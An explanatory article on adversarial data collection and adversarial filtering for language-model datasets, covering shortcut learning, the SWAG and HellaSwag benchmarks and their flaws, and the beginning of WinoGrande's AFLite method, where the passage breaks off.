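# Adversarial data collection and adversarial filtering in language models

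## Shortcut learning and the two ways of making data adversarial

Adversarial data collection and adversarial filtering are two methods of building datasets for language models with the help of an existing model, called the adversary model. In adversarial data collection, people write examples while the adversary model answers them live, and they earn a reward when it makes a mistake. In adversarial filtering, an algorithm uses the adversary model's predictions to keep hard examples or answer options and drop easy ones. Both methods spread from 2018 on, when it became clear that models could score well on popular datasets without having the ability the datasets were meant to test.

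### The tasks and the training

Much of the early work used natural language inference (NLI), in which a model gets two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might or might not be true. These examples come from the instructions for SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, saw photo captions and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence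 Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) followed with MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English.

In multiple-choice completion, the model picks the most likely continuation of a situation. In one item from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a woman on stage sits down at a piano. The right ending has her nervously setting her fingers on the keys, while a wrong one has her sitting on a bench as her sister plays with a doll. In extractive question answering, the model is given a passage and a question, and the answer is a stretch of the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes an example with a paragraph on the weather, where the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

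Models for these tasks were usually trained in two stages, which *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes. During pretraining, the model read 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia and learned to guess words that the researchers had hidden. Fine-tuning then trained a separate copy of the model on labelled examples of each task. For one group of tasks, the datasets ranged from 2,500 to 392,000 examples, and fine-tuning on any of them took at most an hour on a single specialised processor. Fine-tuning lets a small dataset strongly influence a model, so if the examples happen to share some regularity, the model can learn that instead of the task. Developers of current models mostly put test questions straight into the prompt, but they still train on smaller, selected datasets after pretraining, a stage known as post-training.

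### Right answers without the premise

A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model get the right answers in a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes. A test drawn from the same source as the training data could not have revealed this, since classifying by position and classifying by shape give the same answers there. Revealing it requires an out-of-domain test, which is drawn from a different source.

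In 2018, two research groups found similar behavior in NLI models using a partial-input test, which scores a model that sees only part of each item. Both groups hid the premise, which should make the task impossible, because nobody can tell whether a sentence about pets on a couch contradicts a text without seeing the text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network that encodes the whole sentence.

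| Dataset | Always giving the commonest label | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The clues came from how people had written the hypotheses. Workers who needed a contradiction often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a caption. For an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one, and for a neutral sentence they added a purpose. Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short. Gururangan and colleagues call such traces annotation artifacts, meaning shortcuts that enter a dataset through the habits of the person or program that wrote it. The instructions may be partly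 to blame. Their model answer for the example about two dogs used the words "animals" and "outdoors" and left out the number, and all three habits appear in the entailed hypotheses.

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, where workers had written the hypotheses from scratch. Human habit was not the only cause, since the model also reached 86.6% on a dataset that a program had generated from existing annotations, beating the best published result for models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis.

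The existence of a shortcut does not show that ordinary models use it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into Easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the Easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that full models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but an item with a give-away word can also be easy for legitimate reasons, and 72.7% is still far above the one in three expected from guessing. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) found that individual words were much less closely associated with a full model's predictions than with the labels. For example, 88% of the items containing "sleeping" were labelled contradiction, but the word was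 only weakly associated with contradiction in the model's output.

Partial-input tests still find shortcuts in current benchmarks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, whose builders had a language model write extra wrong options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. Chandak and colleagues add that a model that sees the question does not necessarily use the shortcut.

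Even the partial-input score is harder to interpret with strong models, because a capable system might infer the question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) questions the usual assumption that such success comes from shallow cues. Letting models reason at length raised their accuracy in 27 of 36 pairings of model and test when they saw the full item, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, takes into account how models get the answer. Items that models could solve from the options had much higher accuracy with the full question, while items the toolkit flagged as real shortcuts had slightly lower accuracy. Success without the question is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't prove that the item is flawed.

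### Writing against a model and selecting against one

Adversarial data collection is meant to make models rely less on superficial patterns by training them on examples that fool a model, as *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) explains. Writers are usually rewarded with money. In that study, a worker earned 75 cents for five questions and 15 cents more for each one the model got wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a writer gets a passage and a target label, writes a hypothesis, and immediately sees the probability the model gives each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to a limit. If it is wrong, other people check whether the writer's label holds, and the example is discarded if they cannot agree. Examples the model answered correctly could still serve as training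 data, but the test sets contain only confirmed errors.

Adversarial filtering starts from existing candidates. Zellers and colleagues introduced the term with SWAG. A language model wrote many wrong endings for each caption, and classifiers learned to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones. Over many rounds, an algorithm replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers identified with others that they misclassified as real. Crowdworkers then checked the remaining endings.

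Adversarial collection and adversarial filtering differ in where the difficulty comes from. In collection, a person invents each example, often in reply to the model's last answer, so the data can include material not found in any existing text. The live model's answer determines whether the attempt counts as a success, and people check whether the label is right. The builders discard disputed examples and, at least for the test set, failed attempts. In filtering, the candidates may come from a program, crowdworkers or existing text, but none is written in response to the adversary model. An algorithm uses model predictions to remove whatever was easy, sometimes a single answer option and sometimes the whole item. Any human review comes afterwards. Filtering is therefore much cheaper per example, but its results can be no better than the best candidates it starts with.

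Gururangan and colleagues had already noticed that filtering out easy examples can create new artifacts. If an algorithm removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", for example, the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses. Filtering can also remove easy examples that teach something true, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead of deleting the examples.

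Adversarial filtering had a forerunner in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), for which Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues discarded passages whose last word any of four language models could predict fairly easily, then had people check the rest. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people survived. A forerunner of adversarial data collection was the Build It Break It contest, which Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. "Breakers" made small changes to sentences to cause errors in other teams' systems, for example turning "I love this movie!" into "I'm mad for this movie!" In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write offensive messages that a classifier passed as safe, and retrained the classifier after each of three rounds.

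### What would count as success

Claims for adversarial data tend to conflate three outcomes: a harder test, a model that is better at ordinary tasks, and a model that depends less on shortcuts. Results from Dinan and colleagues help separate them. They collected 3,000 offensive messages adversarially and another 3,000 by simply asking for them, then trained one classifier on each set, adding the same older data to both. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of offensive messages that were flagged with the share of flagged messages that were offensive.

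| Test | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary crowdworker messages | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The adversarial test was harder, even for a classifier that nobody had been trying to fool. The adversarially trained classifier did worse on both ordinary tests. It is harder to tell whether it relied less on shortcuts. Swear words are one such shortcut. They appeared in 18% of the ordinary messages and under 3% of the adversarial ones, so a classifier that relied on swearing alone would have missed nearly all of the adversarial messages. But the adversarially trained classifier's training and test messages were collected the same way, so some of its gain on the adversarial test may come from familiarity with how people write when they are trying to beat a filter.

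Lower scores are evidence of a harder test only if people still agree on the answers and models other than the adversary model also do worse. Wrong labels and muddled wording lower scores too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test data with 18 different adversary models and found that stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for models in general. In smaller experiments on two adversarially collected datasets, the adversary model's scores fell disproportionately. A model's ranking on such a test therefore depends partly on which adversary the builders used. A harder test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the ability it is meant to measure.

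To show that adversarial data make a generally better model, researchers need to compare a model trained on adversarial examples with one trained on the same number of ordinary examples, and test both on non-adversarial data. If the training sets differ in size, a gain could come from having more data. Kaushik and colleagues also randomly assigned workers to write examples with or without a model in the loop, using the same pool of passages. They then tested the trained models on twelve datasets from other sources.

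Testing whether a model depends less on a shortcut requires data where the shortcut fails, either from another source or altered so that the give-away pattern points to the wrong answer. A low partial-input score for a new dataset is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one kind of classifier found no usable clue in the part it saw, not how a model trained on the data will behave. Removing a shortcut also does not necessarily improve a model. Belinkov and colleagues paired some training hypotheses with random premises and penalised their model when it still predicted the original label. The method could remove much of the hypothesis-only signal, but accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.3% on SNLI and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the Hard items. The penalty may have removed useful information along with the clues.

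### Two routes from a dataset to a better model

A dataset can make a model more capable when the model trains on its examples. It can also do this as a test that no version of the model trains on, when developers compare versions and keep the one that scores best. Bowman and colleagues offered SNLI for both purposes. Nie and colleagues also wanted hard examples to go back into training, and they credited challenging benchmarks with driving progress in AI.

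A shortcut in training data teaches the model a bad rule, while a shortcut in a benchmark can lead developers to prefer the model version that exploits it best and to drop a change that would have helped elsewhere. Researchers can test the effect of training data by training two models and comparing them. A benchmark score has its effect through developers' decisions, so evidence of that effect must include a record that developers chose by the score and some sign that their choices held up on other tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score too high for it to separate them. It can then no longer guide those choices, though its examples might still be useful as training data.

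## SWAG and HellaSwag: wrong answers chosen to fool a classifier

SWAG, the dataset that introduced adversarial filtering in 2018, has 113,000 multiple-choice items about what happens next in a video. People answer 88% of them correctly. The best model at release scored 59%, but BERT scored above 86% the same year. No model matched people on HellaSwag, the 2019 successor, for more than three years. In both datasets, the filtering algorithm changes only the wrong endings and leaves each item's context and right ending as they were.

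### How the algorithm picks wrong endings

Zellers and colleagues started from pairs of consecutive captions for YouTube clips and films. The first caption and the subject of the second became the context, and the rest of the second became the right ending. To produce wrong endings, they trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, on books and then on captions. They used it to generate 1,023 different endings for each context. An item needs only three, but the algorithm needs a large pool to choose from.

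The algorithm first assigns nine of these endings to each item. It then repeats four steps:

1. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. Score the endings in the other 20%. If f is the classifier's score for how real an ending looks, a wrong ending is easy when f(real ending) > f(wrong ending).
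4. In each of those items, replace two easy endings with unused candidates that score higher than the ones they replace.

Because the split changes every round, every item is eventually in the test portion. The process stops when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls. For SWAG, accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. The formal goal is a dataset where a classifier trained on all the items but one still tends to get the remaining item wrong. Such a dataset can stay hard even for a model trained on thousands of examples from the same source.

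One SWAG item might go through a round of filtering as follows, with invented scores. The context is "The woman is now blow drying the dog. The dog", and in the real ending somebody puts the dog in a kennel. The classifier gives the real ending 0.7. One of the nine candidates, "washes her face with the shampoo", gets 0.8, so it stays. A garbled candidate gets 0.1, which makes it easy for the classifier to reject, so the algorithm replaces it with an unused one that scores higher, such as "walks into frame and walks towards the dog" at 0.6. That is still below 0.7, so a later round could remove it too. Both wrong endings are in the published item. A person can rule them out at once because a dog doesn't wash its face with shampoo or walk towards itself.

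The classifiers in SWAG's filter used only stylistic features. Zellers and colleagues combined four small models, using features such as an ending's length, its word choice, the order of common words and parts of speech, and how predictable the text was to a language model. They chose these features because none should reveal what happens next in a video.

An ending meant to be wrong can also get through the filter because it is a good answer, so crowdworkers checked the results. They saw the real ending mixed with five filtered ones, rated each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best. An item went into the dataset if the worker picked the real ending as best or second best, which happened 73.7% of the time. The researchers removed machine-written endings that the worker had picked as best or rated as gibberish. They did not remove endings just for being rated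 likely, and workers gave that rating to a third of all machine-written endings. After the first 1,000 items, only one worker checked each item.

### Why BERT solved SWAG

BERT's score raised the question, posed in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), of whether a high score on such a test shows that a system has common sense. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated this by fine-tuning BERT-Large, the larger of the two main versions of BERT, on altered copies of SWAG. It scored 86.7% with complete items and 74.8% without the context. When they kept the context but scrambled the words of each ending, its score fell by less than 10 points. With no context and scrambled endings, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact items.

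A person would have almost no information for choosing an answer in that last version. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT had mostly learned to recognize stylistic differences between human and machine text. They also found that BERT needed more than 16,000 training examples to approach human accuracy, which suggests that it learned a good deal about this particular dataset during fine-tuning. However, it needed only 64 examples to beat the older model's 59%. A model could hardly learn the clues from so few examples alone, so pretraining probably supplied much of what BERT used.

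The researchers then tested whether a better filter would have fixed SWAG, but its main weakness turned out to be its generator. When they ran the algorithm again on the LSTM's endings with BERT-Large as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because it could recognize nearly all of the LSTM's candidates. When OpenAI's original GPT wrote the endings instead, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

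### Building HellaSwag

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. In each round, they reset BERT-Large to its pretrained state and fine-tuned it again. They kept SWAG's YouTube captions, dropped its film descriptions, and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

With WikiHow text, the researchers could vary the length of the endings. Filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. GPT was more likely to make a mistake that BERT could detect in a longer ending, but longer endings also made the task easier for people. The researchers chose two sentences. At that length, before any human checks, people scored 93.5% and BERT 41.1%.

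The captions caused more trouble because, although the filter held BERT to 25.5%, people scored only 60%. Caption endings averaged 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 41 for WikiHow, and at that length GPT often wrote a plausible ending. In several rounds of human checking, workers saw the real ending with five machine-written ones, and the researchers replaced the machine-written endings that seemed realistic. They then kept the 25,000 caption items and 45,000 WikiHow items on which workers agreed most.

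Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%, and BERT's accuracy also rose. Some of the original difficulty evidently came from endings that were labeled wrong but weren't. The selection also affects what "human level" means on HellaSwag. The published human score is the majority vote of five workers, on items that the builders chose partly because people agreed about them. An individual would probably score somewhat lower.

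### A harder test for more than one model

The gap between people and models in the final scores is much larger than it was on SWAG. ESIM+ELMo, which scored 59% on SWAG, was the best NLI system before BERT.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 95.6% |
| BERT-Large | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| ESIM+ELMo | 59% | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

People agreed on the answers, and models that had played no part in the filtering also did badly, which is good evidence that the test was harder. BERT-Large still scored highest of the models tested, although the researchers had filtered the endings against it. GPT, which had written the wrong endings, scored 41.7%.

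Half of the test items came from activities or how-to topics that did not appear in the training data. BERT-Large scored 45.0% on these and 49.7% on the rest. In one item from a new activity, sharpening knives, a man takes out a sharpening stone and explains how to use it on a knife. BERT-Large put almost all of its probability on an ending in which he uses the knife to smooth the stone.

Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT-Large on each dataset and tested it on the other. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points lower than after training on HellaSwag itself. After training on HellaSwag, it scored 15 points lower on SWAG than after training on SWAG. The gaps were larger for kinds of text absent from the training data. The SWAG-trained model scored 28% on WikiHow items, and the HellaSwag-trained model scored 69% on SWAG's film descriptions.

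The researchers took the 28% as a sign that BERT had hardly needed general commonsense reasoning to solve SWAG. The score is consistent with that, but part of the drop may come from the change of style, since WikiHow endings are three times as long as captions and give instructions instead of describing a scene. The 69% is not clear evidence that HellaSwag taught better reasoning either, because a model that has learned to recognize GPT's writing might also recognize the traces of the LSTM in SWAG's wrong endings.

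### The billion-hour forecast

To estimate roughly how long HellaSwag would stay hard, Zellers and colleagues converted the pretraining of existing models into hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics processor (GPU) that was fast for its time. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of those hours and extended the line to human level. The line reached that level at about 10^9 GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on one processor, assuming no improvements in algorithms or hardware.

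That was in May 2019. By July 25, the public leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept for the test set had an entry at 85.2% from RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT-Large. According to *RoBERTa* (2019), its developers trained it for longer, with larger batches and more data. The first 100,000 training steps took 1,024 GPUs about a day, and the longest run had 500,000 steps, or roughly 120,000 GPU-hours. Those GPUs were faster than the one in the forecast, but the total is still thousands of times less than a billion. This training was enough to close almost four-fifths of the gap between BERT-Large and people.

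Later models improved on HellaSwag both with and without training on it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 79.3% for GPT-3, which saw only a few solved examples in its prompt. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version of Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, on six commonsense datasets and then on HellaSwag alone. The resulting model reached 93.9%. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 reached 95.3% with ten solved examples in its prompt. The leaderboard lists this as the base model, before post-training.

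| Date | Model | Use of HellaSwag examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | Fine-tuning | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuning | 85.2% |
| March 2020 | ALUM | Fine-tuning | 85.6% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A few in the prompt | 79.3% |
| March 2021 | UNICORN | Fine-tuning, after training on six datasets together | 93.9% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Ten in the prompt | 95.3% |

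GPT-4 scored 0.3 points below people overall on HellaSwag. It scored higher than people on WikiHow items (98.0% to 96.5%) and lower on captions (90.1% to 94.0%). A few months earlier, *Task Compass* (2022) had reported human parity on a different HellaSwag leaderboard, using an ensemble of three models trained on many tasks. Both results indicate that HellaSwag was saturated by early 2023. Zellers and colleagues closed their leaderboard in November 2024.

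The forecast explicitly assumed that nothing would improve, but RoBERTa's better training recipe broke that assumption within ten weeks. The fitted line was also a poor guide because HellaSwag's makers had removed wrong endings that BERT-Large, the strongest model available to them, could recognize. This kept the scores of all the available models low, between about 31% and 47%. A line fitted to those scores could not predict the score of a model able to recognize the wrong endings that BERT-Large had missed.

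In another experiment, Zellers and colleagues had filtered WikiHow endings with BERT-Base, a model a third the size of BERT-Large, and BERT-Large scored 63%. In hindsight, this seems to suggest how quickly scores can rise once a model is stronger than the filter, though they took it as a sign that a stronger model would not be enough to solve the task.

OpenAI has not published how much computing GPT-4's training took, so it is uncertain how far off the forecast was for human-level performance. RoBERTa and UNICORN are clearer counterexamples. The researchers had also acknowledged that the forecast could be wrong because future models might find new spurious patterns that give them the answers.

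### What the endings give away

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, tested for such patterns in the 10,042 items of the validation set, whose answers are public and which most developers use. They ran ten models, eight with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. In the main method, they put each ending after the context separately, computed the average log-probability the model gave to each token, and took the ending with the highest average as the model's answer. They then did the same without the context. They also showed the larger models all four options together and asked for the number of the best one.

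| Model and method | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, by probability | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, by probability | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B, by probability | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing a number | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, choosing a number | 86% | 50% | 50% |

On average, 68% of answers stayed the same when the context was removed. Replacing it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect. Chizhov and colleagues concluded that the context isn't decisive in about that share of cases, and that HellaSwag therefore can't accurately measure commonsense reasoning.

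Qwen gained 22 points from the context when the researchers scored endings by probability, so the context clearly mattered despite the 68% match. If Qwen's two sets of answers had been statistically independent, they would still have matched on about 54% of items, because both were often right. The 62% accuracy without context is the more damaging result, since it is far above the 25% expected from guessing.

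The models may have memorized some of the right endings, which come from existing captions and public WikiHow pages that could have been in the pretraining data. Chizhov and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the main explanation, because the models also repeated many of their wrong answers, and memorizing the right endings would not cause that. Pythia, an older model with a billion parameters, gave the same wrong answer both times on 39% of items.

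How the dataset was built offers a better explanation. People wrote all the right endings, and one 2018 model wrote all the wrong ones. Filtering could remove only the wrong endings that BERT-Large recognized, so the rest still differed from human writing in ways that BERT-Large did not detect. A newer language model has learned far more about human text and gives those endings a lower probability than the human-written ones. OLMo 2 scored 65% from the endings alone, while BERT-Large had scored 47.3% with the context and after fine-tuning on about 40,000 HellaSwag examples.

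Not all of these clues are superficial. One WikiHow passage suggests blaming technology for unfinished homework, and BERT-Large chose an ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report. A reader needs some knowledge of the world to reject that ending, but doesn't need to know that the passage is about homework. Success on such an item shows that a model can recognize incoherent text, which is a real ability but not the one HellaSwag is meant to measure.

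In 2019, Zellers and colleagues proposed building a new dataset with the latest generator and filter whenever models solve the current one. Their caption data already showed a problem with this approach, because GPT's short endings were so plausible that people scored only 60% before the human checks. A better generator leaves fewer traces, but it also writes more "wrong" endings that are good answers, which people then have to find and remove. The method works best when the generator makes mistakes that people notice but the filter does not detect.

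### Faulty items and GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to check the quality of the items. They gave it the intended ending for each one. It rejected that ending in 3.7% of items and found at least one other equally good ending in 21.1%. Items with another equally good ending were more common among captions (31.3%) than among WikiHow items (16.3%). This fits the dataset's history, since the captions were the items that had confused people before the checks.

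Claude also found grammatical errors in 6.1% of right endings, while 39.4% of items had an error in at least one wrong ending. Each item has three wrong endings, so if the errors were independent, about 15% of wrong endings would contain one. That is more than twice the rate for right endings, and enough to give a model a useful clue. Length was another clue, since Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

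In a later version of the study, Chizhov and colleagues compared labels from a different annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with those of two people on 100 items. The model's choice of best ending matched one person's 89% of the time and the other's 95%. There was almost no agreement on which other endings were equally good. The number of options that both annotators had marked, divided by the number that either had marked, was 0.03 between the model and each person and 0.07 between the two people. The researchers called this category largely subjective and left it out of their further analysis. The 21.1% is therefore based on one language model's labels for a question that people also disagree on. It suggests that HellaSwag has a fair number of ambiguous items, but it isn't a reliable count of them.

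The original study used Claude's labels to build GoldenSwag, a subset of the validation set. The researchers removed items in which Claude found nonsense or bad grammar in the context or the right ending, grammatical errors in a wrong ending, a disputed answer, several equally good answers, or no good answer. They also removed items whose options differed too much in length. Finally, they removed every remaining item that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. That left 1,525 of the 10,042 items, or about 15%.

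On GoldenSwag, the larger models scored higher than on HellaSwag and the smaller ones scored lower. Without the context, the smaller models fell below chance, as expected after the researchers removed the items those models had answered correctly without it. This final removal step is also a form of adversarial filtering, applied to whole items as in the AFLite algorithm. A stronger model may find clues in GoldenSwag that these ten did not.

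Despite these findings, Epoch AI's *HellaSwag* page, in the research group's guide to benchmarks, still describes the test as one that resists the shallow heuristics of earlier models. That description was true for the models of 2019. The faults matter because developers have used HellaSwag scores to choose between models and between sets of pretraining data. A saturated score also does not mean that the underlying ability is reliable. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues found that some question variations cause language models to answer incorrectly, then built 11,200 test cases in two languages with seven kinds of variant.

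### HellaSwag as training data

A flawed test can still be useful training data. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one of eleven intermediate datasets, then fine-tuned copies of the resulting model on ten target tasks. They compared the results, averaged over three runs, with those of RoBERTa models that had skipped the intermediate step. Training on HellaSwag first raised the average target score from 78.2 to 80.2. Only Cosmos QA, a set of questions about everyday stories, did better, with a gain of 2.6 points. MNLI, which has almost ten times as many examples as HellaSwag, added 0.7 points.

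The average hides a pattern that appears when the targets are in order of size:

| Target task | Training examples | Score without HellaSwag | Change with HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank (NLI) | 250 | 99.1 | −3.1 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 400 | 86.0 | +6.7 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 554 | 67.3 | +3.6 |
| RTE (NLI) | 2,490 | 83.5 | +4.8 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 5,100 | 47.4 | +6.8 |
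| WiC (word meanings) | 5,428 | 70.5 | +0.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,427 | 86.6 | +0.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 74.0 | +0.4 |
| Cosmos QA | 25,588 | 81.9 | 0.0 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 100,730 | 86.0 | +0.2 |

Almost all of RoBERTa's gains from HellaSwag were on tasks with about 5,000 training examples or fewer. Some of those tasks also have tiny evaluation sets. COPA's has 100 questions, so its gain is about seven more correct answers.

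Lourie and colleagues found smaller but more even gains with a mid-sized T5 model of 770 million parameters. They used a set of six commonsense datasets that they call Rainbow, which includes HellaSwag. For each target dataset, they trained the model on the other five first and then on the target alone. Compared with training only on the target, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.2% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and from 81.9% to 83.2% on Cosmos QA. It rose by 1.7 points on each of three other datasets, but only from 82.8% to 83.0% on HellaSwag.

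When the researchers mixed all six datasets together and skipped the final stage of training on the target dataset, accuracy fell to 81.3% on HellaSwag and from 77.0% to 72.1% on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns. On CommonsenseQA, which is not part of Rainbow, a model trained jointly with Rainbow needed about 5,000 examples to match a model trained on CommonsenseQA alone with 10,000. These results are for the datasets as a group, so HellaSwag's own contribution is unknown.

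It is also unclear whether the gains come from common sense. In *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, Chang and Lu (2021) improved results on a variety of target tasks with a much simpler intermediate task, distinguishing real text from text generated with GPT-2. A model can answer many HellaSwag questions in much the same way. HellaSwag can therefore be useful as training data despite the faults that make it a poor test.

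There is also no evidence that filtering made HellaSwag more useful for training. Testing this would require a same-sized version of HellaSwag with unfiltered wrong endings, which neither transfer study included. Cosmos QA, the most helpful intermediate dataset for RoBERTa, was also the only one of the six Rainbow datasets built without adversarial filtering. Intermediate training on Social IQA, a filtered dataset of questions about social situations, lowered RoBERTa's average target score by 7.9 points. The two datasets differ in many other ways, but filtering was neither necessary for a gain nor enough to produce one.

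## WinoGrande and AFLite: removing easily predicted examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes whole examples from a dataset, whereas the filter used for SWAG and HellaSwag replaced only the wrong endings. It needs no text generator, so researchers can run it on almost any existing classification dataset. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a large set of questions about pronouns. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) presented a theory of the method and results on older datasets, including SNLI.

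### Writing the questions

WinoGrande is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of 273 expert-written questions from 2011 about what a pronoun refers to. The questions come in pairs, called twins, that differ by a word that changes the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," the pronoun means the trophy. With "small" in place of "large," it means the suitcase. Since the twins share nearly all their words, word association should not help. But by 2019, models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the test, and an audit had found give-away associations in 13.5% of the questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" removed. The word "removed" is associated with trees far more than with roofs.

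Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences. Every pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which kept the workers from returning to the same few topics. Three other workers then checked each of the 77,000 questions. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the answer could not be guessed from just the words right around the pronoun. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed. In the finished dataset, a blank replaces the pronoun and the model picks one of two options, so guessing scores 50%.

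These checks apply to one question at a time. Workers who each see only a few questions can all miss a pattern that runs through thousands, and AFLite was meant to catch such patterns.

### How AFLite scores and removes examples

AFLite works on embeddings, lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, used another 1,000 for validation, and discarded all 6,000. With the resulting model they computed an embedding for each of the remaining 47,000 questions. These embeddings stay fixed for the whole procedure, which is what makes it light. HellaSwag's builders had to retrain BERT-Large in every round. One round of AFLite on WinoGrande goes as follows:

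1. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings and answers. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and picks an answer from the total.
2. Let the classifier predict the answer to every question it did not train on.
3. Do this 64 times, with a new random draw each time.
4. Give each question a predictability score: the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions made for it.
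5. Take the questions that score at least 0.75 and remove the 500 highest, or all of them if there are fewer than 500.

The next round starts with the remaining questions. The procedure stops after a round that removes fewer than 500 questions, or once 10,000 or fewer are left.

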